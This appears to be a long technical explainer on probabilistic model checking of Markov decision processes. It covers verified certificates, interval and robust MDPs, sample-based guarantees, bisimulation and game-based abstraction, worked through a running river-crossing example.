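With a value of 0.9 in both states, "dash" gives only 0.7 and "cross" only 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.77, so neither is increasing. Only "scout" and "back" remain. A and B would then each need a higher rank than the other, which is impossible with finite ranks, so the checker rejects the certificate.

The following certificate passes and proves that Pmax from A lies between 0.714 and 0.715:

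| State | Lower bound | Rank | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.714 | 2 | 0.715 |
| B | 0.714 | 1 | 0.715 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | ∞ | 0 |

For the lower bound, "cross" gives 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.714 = 0.7142, so it is increasing and can lead from B to G. "Scout" is also increasing and leads from A to B. For the upper bound, the best action in both states gives exactly 0.715, so neither number rises.

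The ranks work because they define a policy, much as the shortest routes gave an optimal memoryless policy. In each state, the policy takes an increasing action that can lead to a lower rank. Under this policy, the expected value of the current state's stored number never falls, and with probability 1 the system reaches either the target or a state whose number is 0. Since a target's number is at most 1, the probability of reaching the target is at least the starting state's number.

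The new certificates require only the ranks, whereas earlier ones either excluded end components or required evidence that the program had found all of them. For a lower bound on Pmin, the second condition must hold for every action, because the bound must hold for every policy.

The checker uses exact fractions and has no tolerance, so it also catches the solver errors in the two-chain model. If a solver reports 1/2 as an upper bound on the maximum, one update raises the value at the start state by 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, and the checker rejects the answer because it allows no rise, however small.

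### Producing and checking certificates

An exact method produces the numbers for a certificate automatically, because the true values pass the tests for both bounds. Floating-point interval iteration often produces numbers that fail these tests. Its bounds may be accurate to six digits, but a rounding error in the last digit can make an exact update change a number in the wrong direction.

Chatterjee and colleagues use two remedies, safe rounding and smoothing. Smoothing replaces each estimate x with γ · x + (1 − γ) · y, where y is the result of the usual Bellman update and γ is between 0 and 1. Smoothing eventually makes the estimates change strictly in one direction at every step, which leaves some room for rounding errors, but it also slows the method down. Safe rounding combined with smoothing at γ = 0.05 worked best.

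A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that every certificate meeting the conditions gives correct bounds, and that the checking algorithm tests these conditions correctly. Isabelle then generated an executable checker from the verified definitions. Storm produces the certificates, and its own checks had already revealed several bugs while the developers were writing the new code.

They tested the method on 447 instances, 366 of them from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. Exact policy iteration, interval iteration or both produced valid certificates for 396 instances. This was the first formal certification of the set's reference results.

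Producing a certificate typically at most doubled the running time of exact policy iteration, and usually multiplied that of interval iteration by 1.5 to 4. For exact policy iteration, also running the verified checker roughly doubled the time again and made more instances exceed the time or memory limit. The checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to a million. Much of this time was spent reading the files. With more than ten million states, producing the certificate usually took too long.

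The verified interval iteration of Kohlen and colleagues handles larger models, but its proof covers only that program. A certificate can confirm the result of any method, including a commercial solver whose code is secret. Both guarantees take the explicit list of states and transitions as given. The programs that build this list from a modelling language remain unverified, as do those that write and read the certificate files.

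## Unknown probabilities: intervals and sampling

A certificate confirms a result for one model, and the result can still mislead if the model's probabilities are wrong. In the crossing example, "cross" leads to the goal with probability exactly 0.5. In practice, someone has to estimate this number by watching travellers, and after a few hundred observations they know only that it probably lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The usual approach is to put an interval around each estimate and compute the lowest and highest possible values of Pmax.

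### Two readings of an interval MDP

An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper limit for every transition probability. Any choice of probabilities within these limits yields an ordinary MDP, as long as the probabilities of each action add up to 1. To ensure that such a choice exists, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) requires the lower limits of each action to add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. Robust MDPs are more general and allow other sets of distributions, such as all those within a given distance of an estimate. The same methods apply when the intervals come from merging states or from bounding the output of a neural network.

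The unknown probabilities can be treated as the choices of a second player, conventionally called nature. In the worst case, nature tries to keep the policy from the target, and the value is the highest probability of reaching the target that a single policy can guarantee whatever nature picks. In the best case, nature helps the policy, and the value is the highest probability they can achieve together. The true Pmax lies between these two values if the true probabilities lie within their intervals.

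### The robust Bellman update

For the worst case, the Bellman update needs an inner minimum:

x(s) = max over a in A(s) of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · x(s′).

Here U(s, a) is the set of distributions that nature may choose for action a in state s. For the best case, the inner minimum becomes a maximum.

With intervals, sorting solves the inner step:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current estimates, lowest first.
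2. Give each of them its lower limit.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in sorted order, filling each state up to its upper limit before moving to the next.

The result is the minimum because switching to any other permitted distribution moves probability from a state with a lower estimate to one with an equal or higher estimate. The best case uses the reverse order. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that starts from the estimated distribution and shifts probability from one end of the sorted list to the other. For n successors, this variant takes time proportional to n log n.

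Suppose "cross" has the following limits, while the other actions keep their known probabilities:

| Outcome of "cross" | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The lower limits add up to 0.7, leaving 0.3 to distribute. In the worst case, F receives 0.2 first, which brings it to its upper limit. A receives the remaining 0.1, and G stays at 0.4. A traveller who always scouts and crosses then reaches the goal with probability 0.4 / (1 − 0.3) = 4/7, about 0.571. Dashing guarantees 0.7, so the best policy switches to "dash" and this becomes the worst-case value. Even a traveller already at B should go back and dash, since crossing first would give only 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.61. In the best case, crossing gives 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) = 6/7, about 0.857.

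When the target is a failure, a safety guarantee needs the maximum over both policies and probabilities. For target F, nature again picks 0.3 for F and 0.3 for A, and "scout, then cross" leads to an accident with probability 0.3 / 0.7 = 3/7, about 0.429. The requirement P≤0.3 [F failure], which held in A with the exact probabilities, is undecided with the intervals because some of the permitted MDPs satisfy it and others do not.

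### Solving interval MDPs in practice

Repeating the robust update gives robust value iteration, which *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes is available in PRISM and Storm. Like ordinary value iteration, it needs a stopping rule, and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adapts interval iteration for this purpose. Nature minimises for both the lower and the upper estimates, so both approximate the worst-case value, and the upper estimates are not estimates of the best case.

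An interval MDP is in effect a stochastic game against nature. Nature's choices can be limited to the corners of each set of distributions, but an action with many successors can have exponentially many corners, so writing out the game is often impractical. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) presents a method that uses the connection to games without constructing the game. The method covers undiscounted objectives and gives error bounds at any point in the computation.

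A lower limit of 0 needs special care because it lets nature remove an arrow from the graph. Suppose a state leads to the goal with a probability in [0, 0.1] and otherwise back to itself. The worst-case value is 0, but any positive probability would give a value of 1.

Several policies can share the same worst-case value but differ in other cases. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tested PRISM on grid worlds where a robot could choose between two kinds of action. The first had a fixed probability of slipping, and the second had a slipping probability in an interval whose upper limit was that fixed value. Both are equally good in the worst case, but the second may be better and is never worse. PRISM's policies did not always choose the second kind. A second run of value iteration found the better actions by using the best-case probabilities and considering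 only policies that are optimal in the worst case. This less than doubled the running time.

### Independence between states

The robust update lets nature choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, an assumption called (s, a)-rectangularity. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains how dynamic programming extends to robust MDPs under this assumption. Asadi and colleagues point out that the assumption suits probabilities estimated from data, since each action's probabilities come from its own samples.

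Assuming that the probabilities in each state vary independently can make the bounds too pessimistic when a common cause affects several states. Suppose a traveller must cross two bridges, and the wind helps on one and hinders on the other, so the chances of success are p and 1 − p, with p between 0.4 and 0.6. If p can differ between the bridges, the worst case is a 0.4 chance at each, and the traveller succeeds with probability 0.16. If the same wind affects both bridges, p must be the same for both, and the worst case is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24. The bound of 0.16 is still correct, but lower than it needs to be.

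*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) also considers s-rectangular uncertainty, where the unknown transition probabilities of different actions in the same state may depend on each other. The best policy may then have to be randomized. Suppose one action succeeds with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p can be anywhere in [0.4, 0.6]. Always choosing the same action guarantees a success probability of only 0.4, while choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees 0.5.

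### Complexity results for discounted values

Several papers from 2026 establish how hard it is to solve robust MDPs exactly, but only for discounted rewards. For a fixed discount factor, Asadi and colleagues proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial when all intervals of an action extend equally far on either side of an estimate. Zhong and Ye extended this result to arbitrary intervals and several other kinds of uncertainty.

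Zhong and Ye also showed how to write a robust MDP with (s, a)-rectangular sets defined by linear inequalities as a single linear program. For a fixed discount factor, the construction takes strongly polynomial time. They noted that a strongly polynomial algorithm for this whole class would also give one for linear programming, which was then an open problem. OpenAI's algorithm for linear programming, released the following month, solves their program in strongly polynomial time, so the whole class now has such an algorithm.

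The problem may be harder when the discount factor is part of the input. Suilen and Pérez studied whether some policy guarantees at least a given discounted reward. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the question is in NP, because a linear program can check a proposed policy in polynomial time. Under s-rectangularity, they proved only the weaker bound of PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

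Suilen and Pérez also proved that the question is at least as hard as solving parity games, which had no known polynomial-time algorithm at the time. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games without random states, which the later algorithm of Lu and colleagues solves in polynomial time. The comparison with parity games is therefore no longer evidence that robust MDPs are hard.

The bounds for a fixed discount factor do not carry over to Pmax because approximating reachability may require a discount factor exponentially close to 1, as in ordinary MDPs.

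### From samples to intervals

Statistical model checking draws conclusions about a system from simulated runs, with a stated confidence. Suppose an observer tries an action n times and records how often it leads to a particular state. Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed frequency differs from the true probability by at most

c = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2c²). With c = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the observer needs 185 samples to estimate one probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

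"Cross" has three possible outcomes, and all three intervals should be correct at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities. Each interval may therefore have an error probability of 0.05/3, which raises the number of samples to 240. If the observed frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the intervals are those in the table.

The same rule divides the permitted error among all the unknown probabilities in a model. The number of samples needed per action grows only logarithmically with the number of unknown probabilities. With a million of them, each action needs 876 samples for the same precision.

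Halving the interval width takes four times as many samples. In the crossing example, to prove that "scout, then cross" is better than dashing, we must show that its worst-case value exceeds 0.7. If the observed frequencies match the true probabilities, the worst case is (0.5 − c) / 0.7, so c must be below 0.01. That takes about 24,000 samples of "cross", compared with 240 for the wider intervals.

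### What samples alone cannot show

Suppose a state leads to the goal with an unknown probability p and otherwise back to itself. Pmax is 1 if p is positive and 0 if p is 0. Even after a million failed attempts, p could still be 10⁻¹², so no finite number of failed attempts can determine Pmax. Such a small probability would hardly matter with a time limit or a discount factor, but estimating unbounded reachability from samples requires additional knowledge about the model.

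In the grey-box setting, the learner knows the graph, meaning which transitions have positive probability. In the black-box setting, it doesn't know the graph but knows a lower limit p_min on every positive transition probability. It can then discover the graph by sampling. Once the lower ends of the probability intervals for the successors it has seen add up to more than 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for another successor. For example, if p_min is 0.1, the lower ends must add up to more than 0.9. Those for "cross" add up to only 0.7, so its intervals are not yet narrow enough.

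How the learner obtains samples also matters. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* distinguishes starting in any state, running simulations from the initial state, and using a fixed set of past data. Fixed data can still give correct bounds, but there is no guarantee that they will be narrow. The sampling methods described here deliberately visit dangerous states, so they suit a simulator better than a system already in use.

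### Partial exploration with known probabilities

Simulation is also useful when the probabilities are known but the model is too large to build in full. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, extend a 2014 paper that gave one algorithm for known probabilities and another for unknown ones. With known probabilities, the algorithm works as follows:

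1. Give the target bounds of 1 and 1, states that cannot reach it 0 and 0, and all other states 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a path from the start. In each state, take the action with the highest upper bound, and draw the next state at random, preferably favouring states whose bounds are far apart.
3. Apply the Bellman update to both bounds of the states on the path, from the last state to the first.
4. From time to time, merge the end components among the states visited so far.
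5. Stop when the bounds at the start differ by less than ε.

The program builds states only when it needs them. Suppose the traveller can also take a ferry, which sinks with probability 0.4 and otherwise reaches an island with a million states. Even if every route from the island led to the goal, the ferry would succeed with probability 0.6. After A and B have merged, the upper bound for crossing never falls below 5/7, so the simulation never takes the ferry and the program can solve the model without exploring the island.

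The resulting bounds are certain, apart from rounding, because the simulation only decides which states to update. Chance affects the running time, but the algorithm finishes with probability 1. The tool PET implements this approach. According to Brázdil and colleagues, the approach speeds up the analysis of some families of models by orders of magnitude, but in others it has to explore nearly every state.

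Long paths with frequent restarts are difficult for this approach. Ashok and colleagues give the example of a protocol that fails only after several messages in a row are lost, and returns to the start whenever one gets through. A single simulation can then take a very long time to finish. They address this with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of states from the start and begins new simulations at its leaves, which are already closer to the failure. On larger models, they found that combining tree search with guided simulation worked more reliably than guided simulation alone, with little overhead.

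### Guarantees with unknown probabilities

For Markov chains, a statistical model checker can simulate many runs and count how many reach the target. In an MDP, it also has to find the policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the target. Some tools choose actions at random or test a sample of policies, but this gives only a statistical lower bound on Pmax. If the target is a failure, the search may have missed a policy that fails more often.

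The second algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues gives both lower and upper bounds. It cannot compute the average of the successors' bounds exactly, so it estimates it from many sampled successors before changing a bound. It also identifies end components statistically, since a region where a simulation stays for long enough is probably an end component. The algorithm needs a lower limit on the transition probabilities and upper limits on the numbers of states and actions. Its result is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning it is within ε of Pmax with probability at least 1 − δ.

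The 2025 version corrects several errors in the original proofs. One proof had applied a statistical inequality for independent events to dependent ones. Brázdil and colleagues also show that the algorithm does not always end up following a nearly optimal policy, contrary to the original paper's claim. The new proofs still establish the PAC guarantee for the value.

Earlier methods with PAC guarantees were mainly of theoretical interest. According to *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019), they could take longer than the age of the universe on models with a handful of states. The paper's algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. It estimates the individual transition probabilities, builds an interval MDP from them, and solves it for lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching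 the goal. If the bounds are too far apart, it collects more samples and repeats these steps.

### Using fewer samples

Hoeffding's inequality applies to many kinds of random quantities, so the intervals it gives are wider than necessary for simple frequencies. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, recommend two intervals designed for frequencies, the Clopper-Pearson interval and a corrected version of the Wilson interval. On their benchmarks, either one reduced the number of samples needed to estimate all transition probabilities by a factor of about 1.3 on average.

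Using the graph saves far more samples. An action with one successor needs no samples, and for an action with two successors, estimating one probability is enough. Probabilities inside an end component do not need to be estimated, since all its states have the same Pmax. In the crossing example, only "dash" and "cross" need samples.

Meggendorfer and colleagues tested all their improvements together on nine models and measured how many samples they needed to match the precision of the older method. The improvements reduced the number of samples by a factor of between 2 and 134, and by more than 10 on six of the models. For one version of a network protocol, they needed 455 samples instead of 61,140.

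A 95% confidence interval is valid only for a number of samples fixed in advance, but these algorithms keep sampling until the result looks precise enough. With repeated checks, the probability that at least one interval is wrong can be far above 5%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* shows that this mistake invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier methods. It found no case in which the existing programs reliably failed, probably because the Hoeffding intervals they use are so wide.

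The 2019 algorithm avoids the mistake by dividing the permitted error among the rounds, although its original code contained a bug in this step. With a confidence sequence, the learner only has to divide the permitted error among the state-action pairs. The sequence gives a new interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain the true probability. The learner can therefore stop at any time, and it can update the bounds without waiting for a round to end.

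The most efficient version directly bounds the average value of an action's successors, which is the quantity the Bellman update uses, instead of estimating individual probabilities. On average, it used 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while a corrected version of the 2019 algorithm used 50 times as many. Much of this difference comes from better intervals and a better schedule of rounds, since the best method that still worked in rounds used only 5.9 times as many.

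## Merging states: abstraction with bounds

Partial exploration helps when many states hardly affect the result, but many models have too many states that do. Ten parallel processes with ten states each can have 10 billion combined states. In the tests of Baier and colleagues, the largest model that Storm solved had 2 billion states and took up to 26 minutes with a partly compressed representation. An abstraction is a smaller model, usually made by merging states, whose results bound or approximate those of the original. Merging states that behave alike preserves Pmax exactly, while merging states that differ gives a lower and an upper bound on it. If the bounds are too far apart, a program can split the merged states again.

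### Probabilistic bisimulation

A partition divides the states into groups, or blocks. It is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same block satisfy two conditions:

- Both are target states, or neither is. (If the property uses other labels, s and t must agree on those too.)
- For every action of s, t has an action with the same total probability of moving into each block, and vice versa.

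Larsen and Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation in the early 1990s, and Segala adapted it to MDPs. Bisimilar states can have different successors, because only their total probabilities of moving into each block have to agree.

Suppose the traveller's road has two crossing points. The first has a start A₁ and a lookout B₁, and the second has A₂ and B₂. "Dash", "scout" and "back" work as before at each point. A failed "cross" from B₁ leads back to A₁ with probability 0.3. From B₂ it leads to A₁ with probability 0.1 and to A₂ with probability 0.2. Partition refinement finds the states that can be merged:

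1. Put the target states in one block and all other states in another.
2. For each action of each state, compute the total probability of moving into each block.
3. Split every block whose states differ in these probabilities, keeping together the states that have the same set of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no block splits.

The first partition is {G} and {A₁, A₂, B₁, B₂, F}. The probability of moving straight to G is 0.7 for "dash", 0.5 for "cross" and 0 for every action of F, so the second block splits into {A₁, A₂}, {B₁, B₂} and {F}. In the next round, "cross" leads from both lookouts to G with probability 0.5, to the block of starts with 0.3 and to F with 0.2. No block splits further, and the merged model is the original four-state crossing example.

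Every round except the last creates at least one new block, so n states need at most n rounds. The algorithm never separates two bisimilar states, so it finds the smallest model that this kind of merging allows.

Merging bisimilar states preserves Pmax because value iteration gives them equal estimates at every step. At the start, all states in a block have the same estimate, which is 1 for targets and 0 for the others. If the estimates agree within every block, the average for an action depends only on its total probability of moving to each block. Bisimilar states have the same sets of totals, so their best averages, which are the next estimates, also agree, and so do the limits. The same argument applies to Pmin and to reachability within a time limit. A and B in the original example are not bisimilar, but they form an end component. Merging an end component preserves Pmax but not the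 number of steps.

Baier and colleagues measured reductions by a factor of up to 10,000 on PRISM's benchmark models. For several models, though, the merging exceeded the limit of 10,000 seconds or 16 GB of memory. One remedy is to minimise each component of a system before combining them. This is safe because replacing a component with a bisimilar one leaves the combined system bisimilar. It reduced a model with 1.6 billion states and 7 billion transitions to a very small one. Another remedy is to exploit symmetry, for example between identical processes. Symmetry is often easier to detect, but relying on it may miss other states that could be merged.

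### One merged state, two players

Bisimulation requires exact equality. If one lookout had a success probability of 0.5 and the other 0.5001, they would have to stay separate. Most large reductions therefore merge states that differ.

Consider two states u and v, each with two actions that lead to the goal with the following probabilities and otherwise to failure:

| State | First action | Second action |
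|---|---|---|
| u | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| v | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The simplest abstraction merges u and v into one state with all four of their actions. Its Pmax is 0.9 and its Pmin is 0.2, so the true Pmax of both u and v lies between 0.2 and 0.9. The lower bound is poor because Pmin is the probability when the policy picks the worst action. Pooling the actions mixes the choice of action, which the policy controls, with the choice between u and v, which it does not.

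Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, separate the choice of state from the choice of action by turning the abstraction into a stochastic game. The state player picks one of the merged concrete states, and the action player then picks one of that state's actions. For the lower bound on Pmax, the state player tries to prevent success and picks v, where the best action gives 0.6. For the upper bound, the players cooperate, so the state player picks u, where the best action gives 0.9. Pmax therefore lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

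The game also gives separate bounds on Pmin. If both players try to avoid the goal, they reach it with probability 0.2, which is the lower bound. If only the action player tries to avoid it, the state player picks v and the probability is 0.3, which is the upper bound. In a slightly larger example from the paper, the true Pmin is about 0.789 and the true Pmax about 0.947. Pooling the choices gives an interval of 0.7 to 1 for both, while the game gives 0.7 to 0.889 for Pmin and 0.889 to 1 for Pmax.

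The upper bound on Pmax is the same with and without the game, because cooperating players act like a single policy. A pooled abstraction can therefore be enough to prove that the risk of failure stays below a limit. But if its upper bound exceeds the limit, it usually cannot show whether the system is unsafe or the abstraction is too coarse. The game gives a better lower bound, which would prove the system unsafe if it were above the limit.

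### The game in general

The construction starts from any partition in which the target forms a block of its own. Each round of the game has three moves:

1. The state player picks a concrete state s from the current block b.
2. The action player picks an action a of s.
3. Chance picks the next block b′ with probability P(s, a, b′), the total probability that a leads from s into b′.

When states in the same block have actions with the same probabilities of moving to each block, they give the state player the same option, so the game stores that option only once. If every block has just one option, the partition is a bisimulation and the bounds are exact.

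On the target block, both bounds are 1. For any other block b, they satisfy

- lower bound: x(b) = min over s in b of max over a in A(s) of Σ P(s, a, b′) · x(b′);
- upper bound: y(b) = max over s in b of max over a in A(s) of Σ P(s, a, b′) · y(b′).

As with ordinary Pmax, the least solutions are the right ones, and updates that start from 0 outside the target approach them.

The lower bound is correct because, after n updates, x(b) is at most the maximum probability of reaching the target within n steps from any given state in b. This holds at the start, when every estimate outside the target is 0. If it holds after n updates, the estimates are no higher than the true n-step probabilities, so the value they give for the best action in a state s of b is at most the maximum probability of reaching the target from s within n + 1 steps. The next x(b) is the minimum of these values over b, so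 it is also at most that probability. The same argument with the inequalities reversed works for the upper bound.

The lower bound also comes with a policy for the original MDP. In state s, the policy takes the action that the action player's optimal strategy would take if the state player had picked s. The real system then behaves like one possible state player, and the strategy guarantees the lower bound against every state player.

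In the original crossing example, suppose A and B form one block. The pooled abstraction gives a lower bound of 0, because "scout" and "back" can keep the traveller in the block forever. The game gives a lower bound of 0.7 and an upper bound of 5/7, which is the true value. Its lower bound is below the true value because the state player can pick A every time, even just after the traveller has scouted and should be at B, and dashing is then the best option. A merged state does not record how the system entered it, so the state player can make moves that are impossible in the original.

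### Splitting where the bounds disagree

Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, automated the choice of partition:

1. Start with three blocks: the initial states, the target states and all the rest.
2. Build the game and compute both bounds, recording which states the state player picks for each.
3. If the bounds at the start are close enough, stop and return them.
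4. Otherwise, split blocks according to the recorded choices and return to step 2.

For the block {u, v}, the state player picks v for the lower bound and u for the upper bound, so the loop splits the block. Suppose the system starts in a state that leads to u or v with probability 0.5 each. Before the split, the bounds at the start are 0.6 and 0.9. After the split, both are 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.75.

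Strategy-based refinement takes one optimal choice for each bound and splits the block into up to three parts: states that match the first choice, states that match the second, and the rest. Value-based refinement considers all optimal choices and splits the block into up to four parts, since some states may attain both bounds. If another state had slightly different actions from u but the same best value, value-based refinement could keep the two together.

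As long as the bounds differ somewhere, at least one block splits. If a single choice of states attained both bounds in every block, the state player could keep that choice in both computations, and the bounds would be equal. The loop therefore terminates on every finite MDP, at the latest when each state has its own block. It also terminates on infinite MDPs with a finite bisimulation, because neither method separates bisimilar states. A finer partition never makes a bound worse.

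The bounds at the initial state can improve unevenly. The loop improves bounds throughout the model, and some splits affect the initial state only after later splits have been made. On models of an Ethernet protocol, Kattenbelt and colleagues saw bounds that barely moved for several rounds and then jumped.

### Smaller models, but not always faster

In the first experiments, Kwiatkowska and colleagues chose the partition by hand. They studied the Zeroconf protocol, in which a new device picks a network address at random and asks the other devices four times whether it is taken. Messages can get lost, so the device may end up with an address that is already in use. The abstraction records only whether an address is free, not which address it is. With eight existing devices and 64 addresses, this reduced 838,905 states to 881. Adding more addresses did not make the abstraction larger.

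With 32 addresses, the minimum probability of ending up with a free address was about 0.99997, and the bounds were 0.99985 and 0.9999995. These bounds are close together, but the corresponding bounds on the risk of failure, about 0.00015 and 0.0000005, differ by a factor of almost 300. Whether an abstraction is precise enough therefore depends on whether the probability of success or the risk of failure matters.

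The automatic loop found even smaller abstractions. For the same model with 64 addresses, its abstraction had 877 states, and the bounds differed by less than 0.01%. The table below lists the largest instance of each case study. The queries are for minimum probabilities or maximum expected times, which the same construction can bound.

| Model | States in the MDP | States in the abstraction | Time for the loop | Time for PRISM on the full MDP |
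|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 2,092,513 | 855 | 3,300 s | 270 s |
| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 3,605 | 4,625 s | 90 s |
| Ethernet | 2,221,189 | 3,176 | 3,580 s | 134 s |
| FireWire | 84,152 | 7,956 | 833 s | 25 s |
| Randomised consensus | 1,257,216 | 4,144 | 34,133 s | 14,956 s |

The largest reduction was a factor of about 2,400, yet PRISM solved every full model in less time than the prototype took. One reason is that the prototype first built the full MDP and then derived every game from it. For Zeroconf, this took 3,287 of the 3,300 seconds, while solving all the games took about seven. For FireWire, solving the games took most of the time. Value-based refinement usually gave smaller abstractions than the strategy-based method. On the FireWire model in the table, however, it needed 2,379 rounds and 7,681 seconds, compared with 203 rounds and 833 seconds for the strategy-based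 method.

These experiments show that small and precise abstractions exist, but not that the loop can handle models too large for PRISM. To handle such models, a program has to build the game directly from the description of the system. Predicate abstraction does this by grouping states according to conditions such as "the counter is above 3". Later work combined it with the game construction to verify network programs written in C, which earlier probabilistic tools could not handle.

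The upper bounds in these experiments are also not guaranteed, because the program computed them by naive value iteration from below and may have stopped too early. A sound stopping rule for games avoids this.

Magnifying-lens abstraction stores bounds only for whole regions of states and computes values for individual states one region at a time. At best, it reduces N states to about √N. Three-valued abstraction allows the answer "don't know" besides true and false. Baier and colleagues cite a hand-crafted example for a queueing system that reduced 10²⁷⁸ states to 1.2 million and still gave six correct decimals.

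### How hard stochastic games are

For the upper bound on Pmax and the lower bound on Pmin, the players cooperate, so the abstraction is an ordinary MDP that linear programming can solve in polynomial time. The other two bounds require solving a game in which the players have opposed aims.

In such a game, each player has an optimal strategy that is memoryless and deterministic. Fixing one player's strategy leaves an MDP for the other. A strategy for the maximising player can therefore prove that the value is at least 0.6, and a strategy for the minimising player can prove that it is below 0.6. These strategies are harder to find than to check, which takes polynomial time. Deciding whether the value is at least 0.6 is therefore in both NP and coNP, so it cannot be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP.

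For decades, the best general algorithms needed more than polynomial time. Halman's *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games, Parity Games, Mean Payoff Games* gave the first strongly subexponential algorithm for these games by treating them as a generalisation of linear programming. Subexponential running times grow more slowly than any exponential function, such as 2ⁿ or 1.1ⁿ.

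In October 2026, an internal OpenAI model improved this to quasipolynomial time. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as "Quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games". The full release contained 722 manuscripts, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). A quasipolynomial running time is at most n raised to some fixed power of log n. For n = 1,000, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Lu and colleagues' strongly polynomial algorithm for a fixed number of random states followed later that autumn, but it is of limited use for abstractions, which often have many random choices.

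These results concern the worst case. Kattenbelt and colleagues solved games with thousands of blocks by value iteration.

### Intervals instead of a second player

Another way to merge u and v is to pair their actions and give each pair a probability interval. The first pair leads to the goal with probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the second with probability between 0.2 and 0.3. The result is an interval MDP with a worst-case value of 0.6 and a best-case value of 0.9, the same as in the game.

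The two methods can differ because the players move in a different order. Suppose v's actions were swapped, so that the first gave 0.3 and the second 0.6. The intervals would then be [0.3, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.6]. In the interval MDP, the policy picks an action before nature picks the probability, so it can guarantee only 0.3. In the game, the action player sees the concrete state before choosing, so it can still guarantee 0.6.

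A practical advantage of the lower guarantee is that a controller following the interval MDP's policy only has to know the current block, not whether the system is in u or v. Interval MDPs also suit systems in which the same actions, such as "accelerate" and "brake", are available in every state, because the actions are then already paired.

### Clocks and other continuous states

If a state includes a real number, such as a position or a time, there are infinitely many states, but a finite bisimulation sometimes still exists. A probabilistic timed automaton models a system with real-valued clocks and random transitions, such as a protocol with timeouts. If it has one clock, and its conditions only compare that clock with whole numbers up to 10, then the clock values 2.3 and 2.6 behave alike, because 3 is the next whole number both reach. In this case, 22 groups of clock values are enough: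 the 11 whole numbers from 0 to 10, the 10 gaps between them, and everything above 10.

With several clocks, the grouping must also depend on which clock will reach a whole number first, so the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of clocks. PRISM can verify such automata with the refinement method of Kattenbelt and colleagues, grouping clock values into larger sets and splitting these only where necessary.

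Noise in a continuous state usually rules out a finite bisimulation, because even nearby states have slightly different probabilities. The standard approach is to divide the state space into cells and bound the probability of moving between them:

1. Choose a bounded region and divide it into cells. Add one state for everything outside.
2. For each cell C, action a and cell D, find the lowest and highest probability that a leads into D, over all starting points in C.
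3. Solve the resulting interval MDP for its worst-case and best-case values.
4. If these are too far apart, use smaller cells.

Consider a cart on a track. In each step, it moves forward by a random distance between 0 and 2 metres, with all distances equally likely. From position x, its next position is uniformly distributed between x and x + 2. For a starting point in the cell from 2 to 3 metres, the probabilities are:

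| Next cell | Probability from x | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 m | (3 − x) / 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 4 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 5 m | (x − 2) / 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the goal starts at 4 metres, the probability of reaching it in the next step lies between 0 and 0.5. Dividing the starting cell in two narrows this range to between 0 and 0.25 from the rear half, and between 0.25 and 0.5 from the front half.

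The bounds hold for the continuous system because the true probabilities from every point in a cell lie within the intervals. A controller can use the worst-case policy by looking up the cell that contains the current position. If the edge of the target cuts through a cell, that cell must count as outside the target for the lower bound and inside it for the upper bound.

### The number of cells

A system with d dimensions has kᵈ cells if each axis is divided into k cells. At 100 cells per axis, a cart with a position and a speed needs 10,000 cells, and a drone with three position coordinates and three speeds needs 10¹². That is 500 times as many states as the largest model in the Storm tests. With ten cells per axis, the drone needs a million, but the bounds may then be too wide to be useful.

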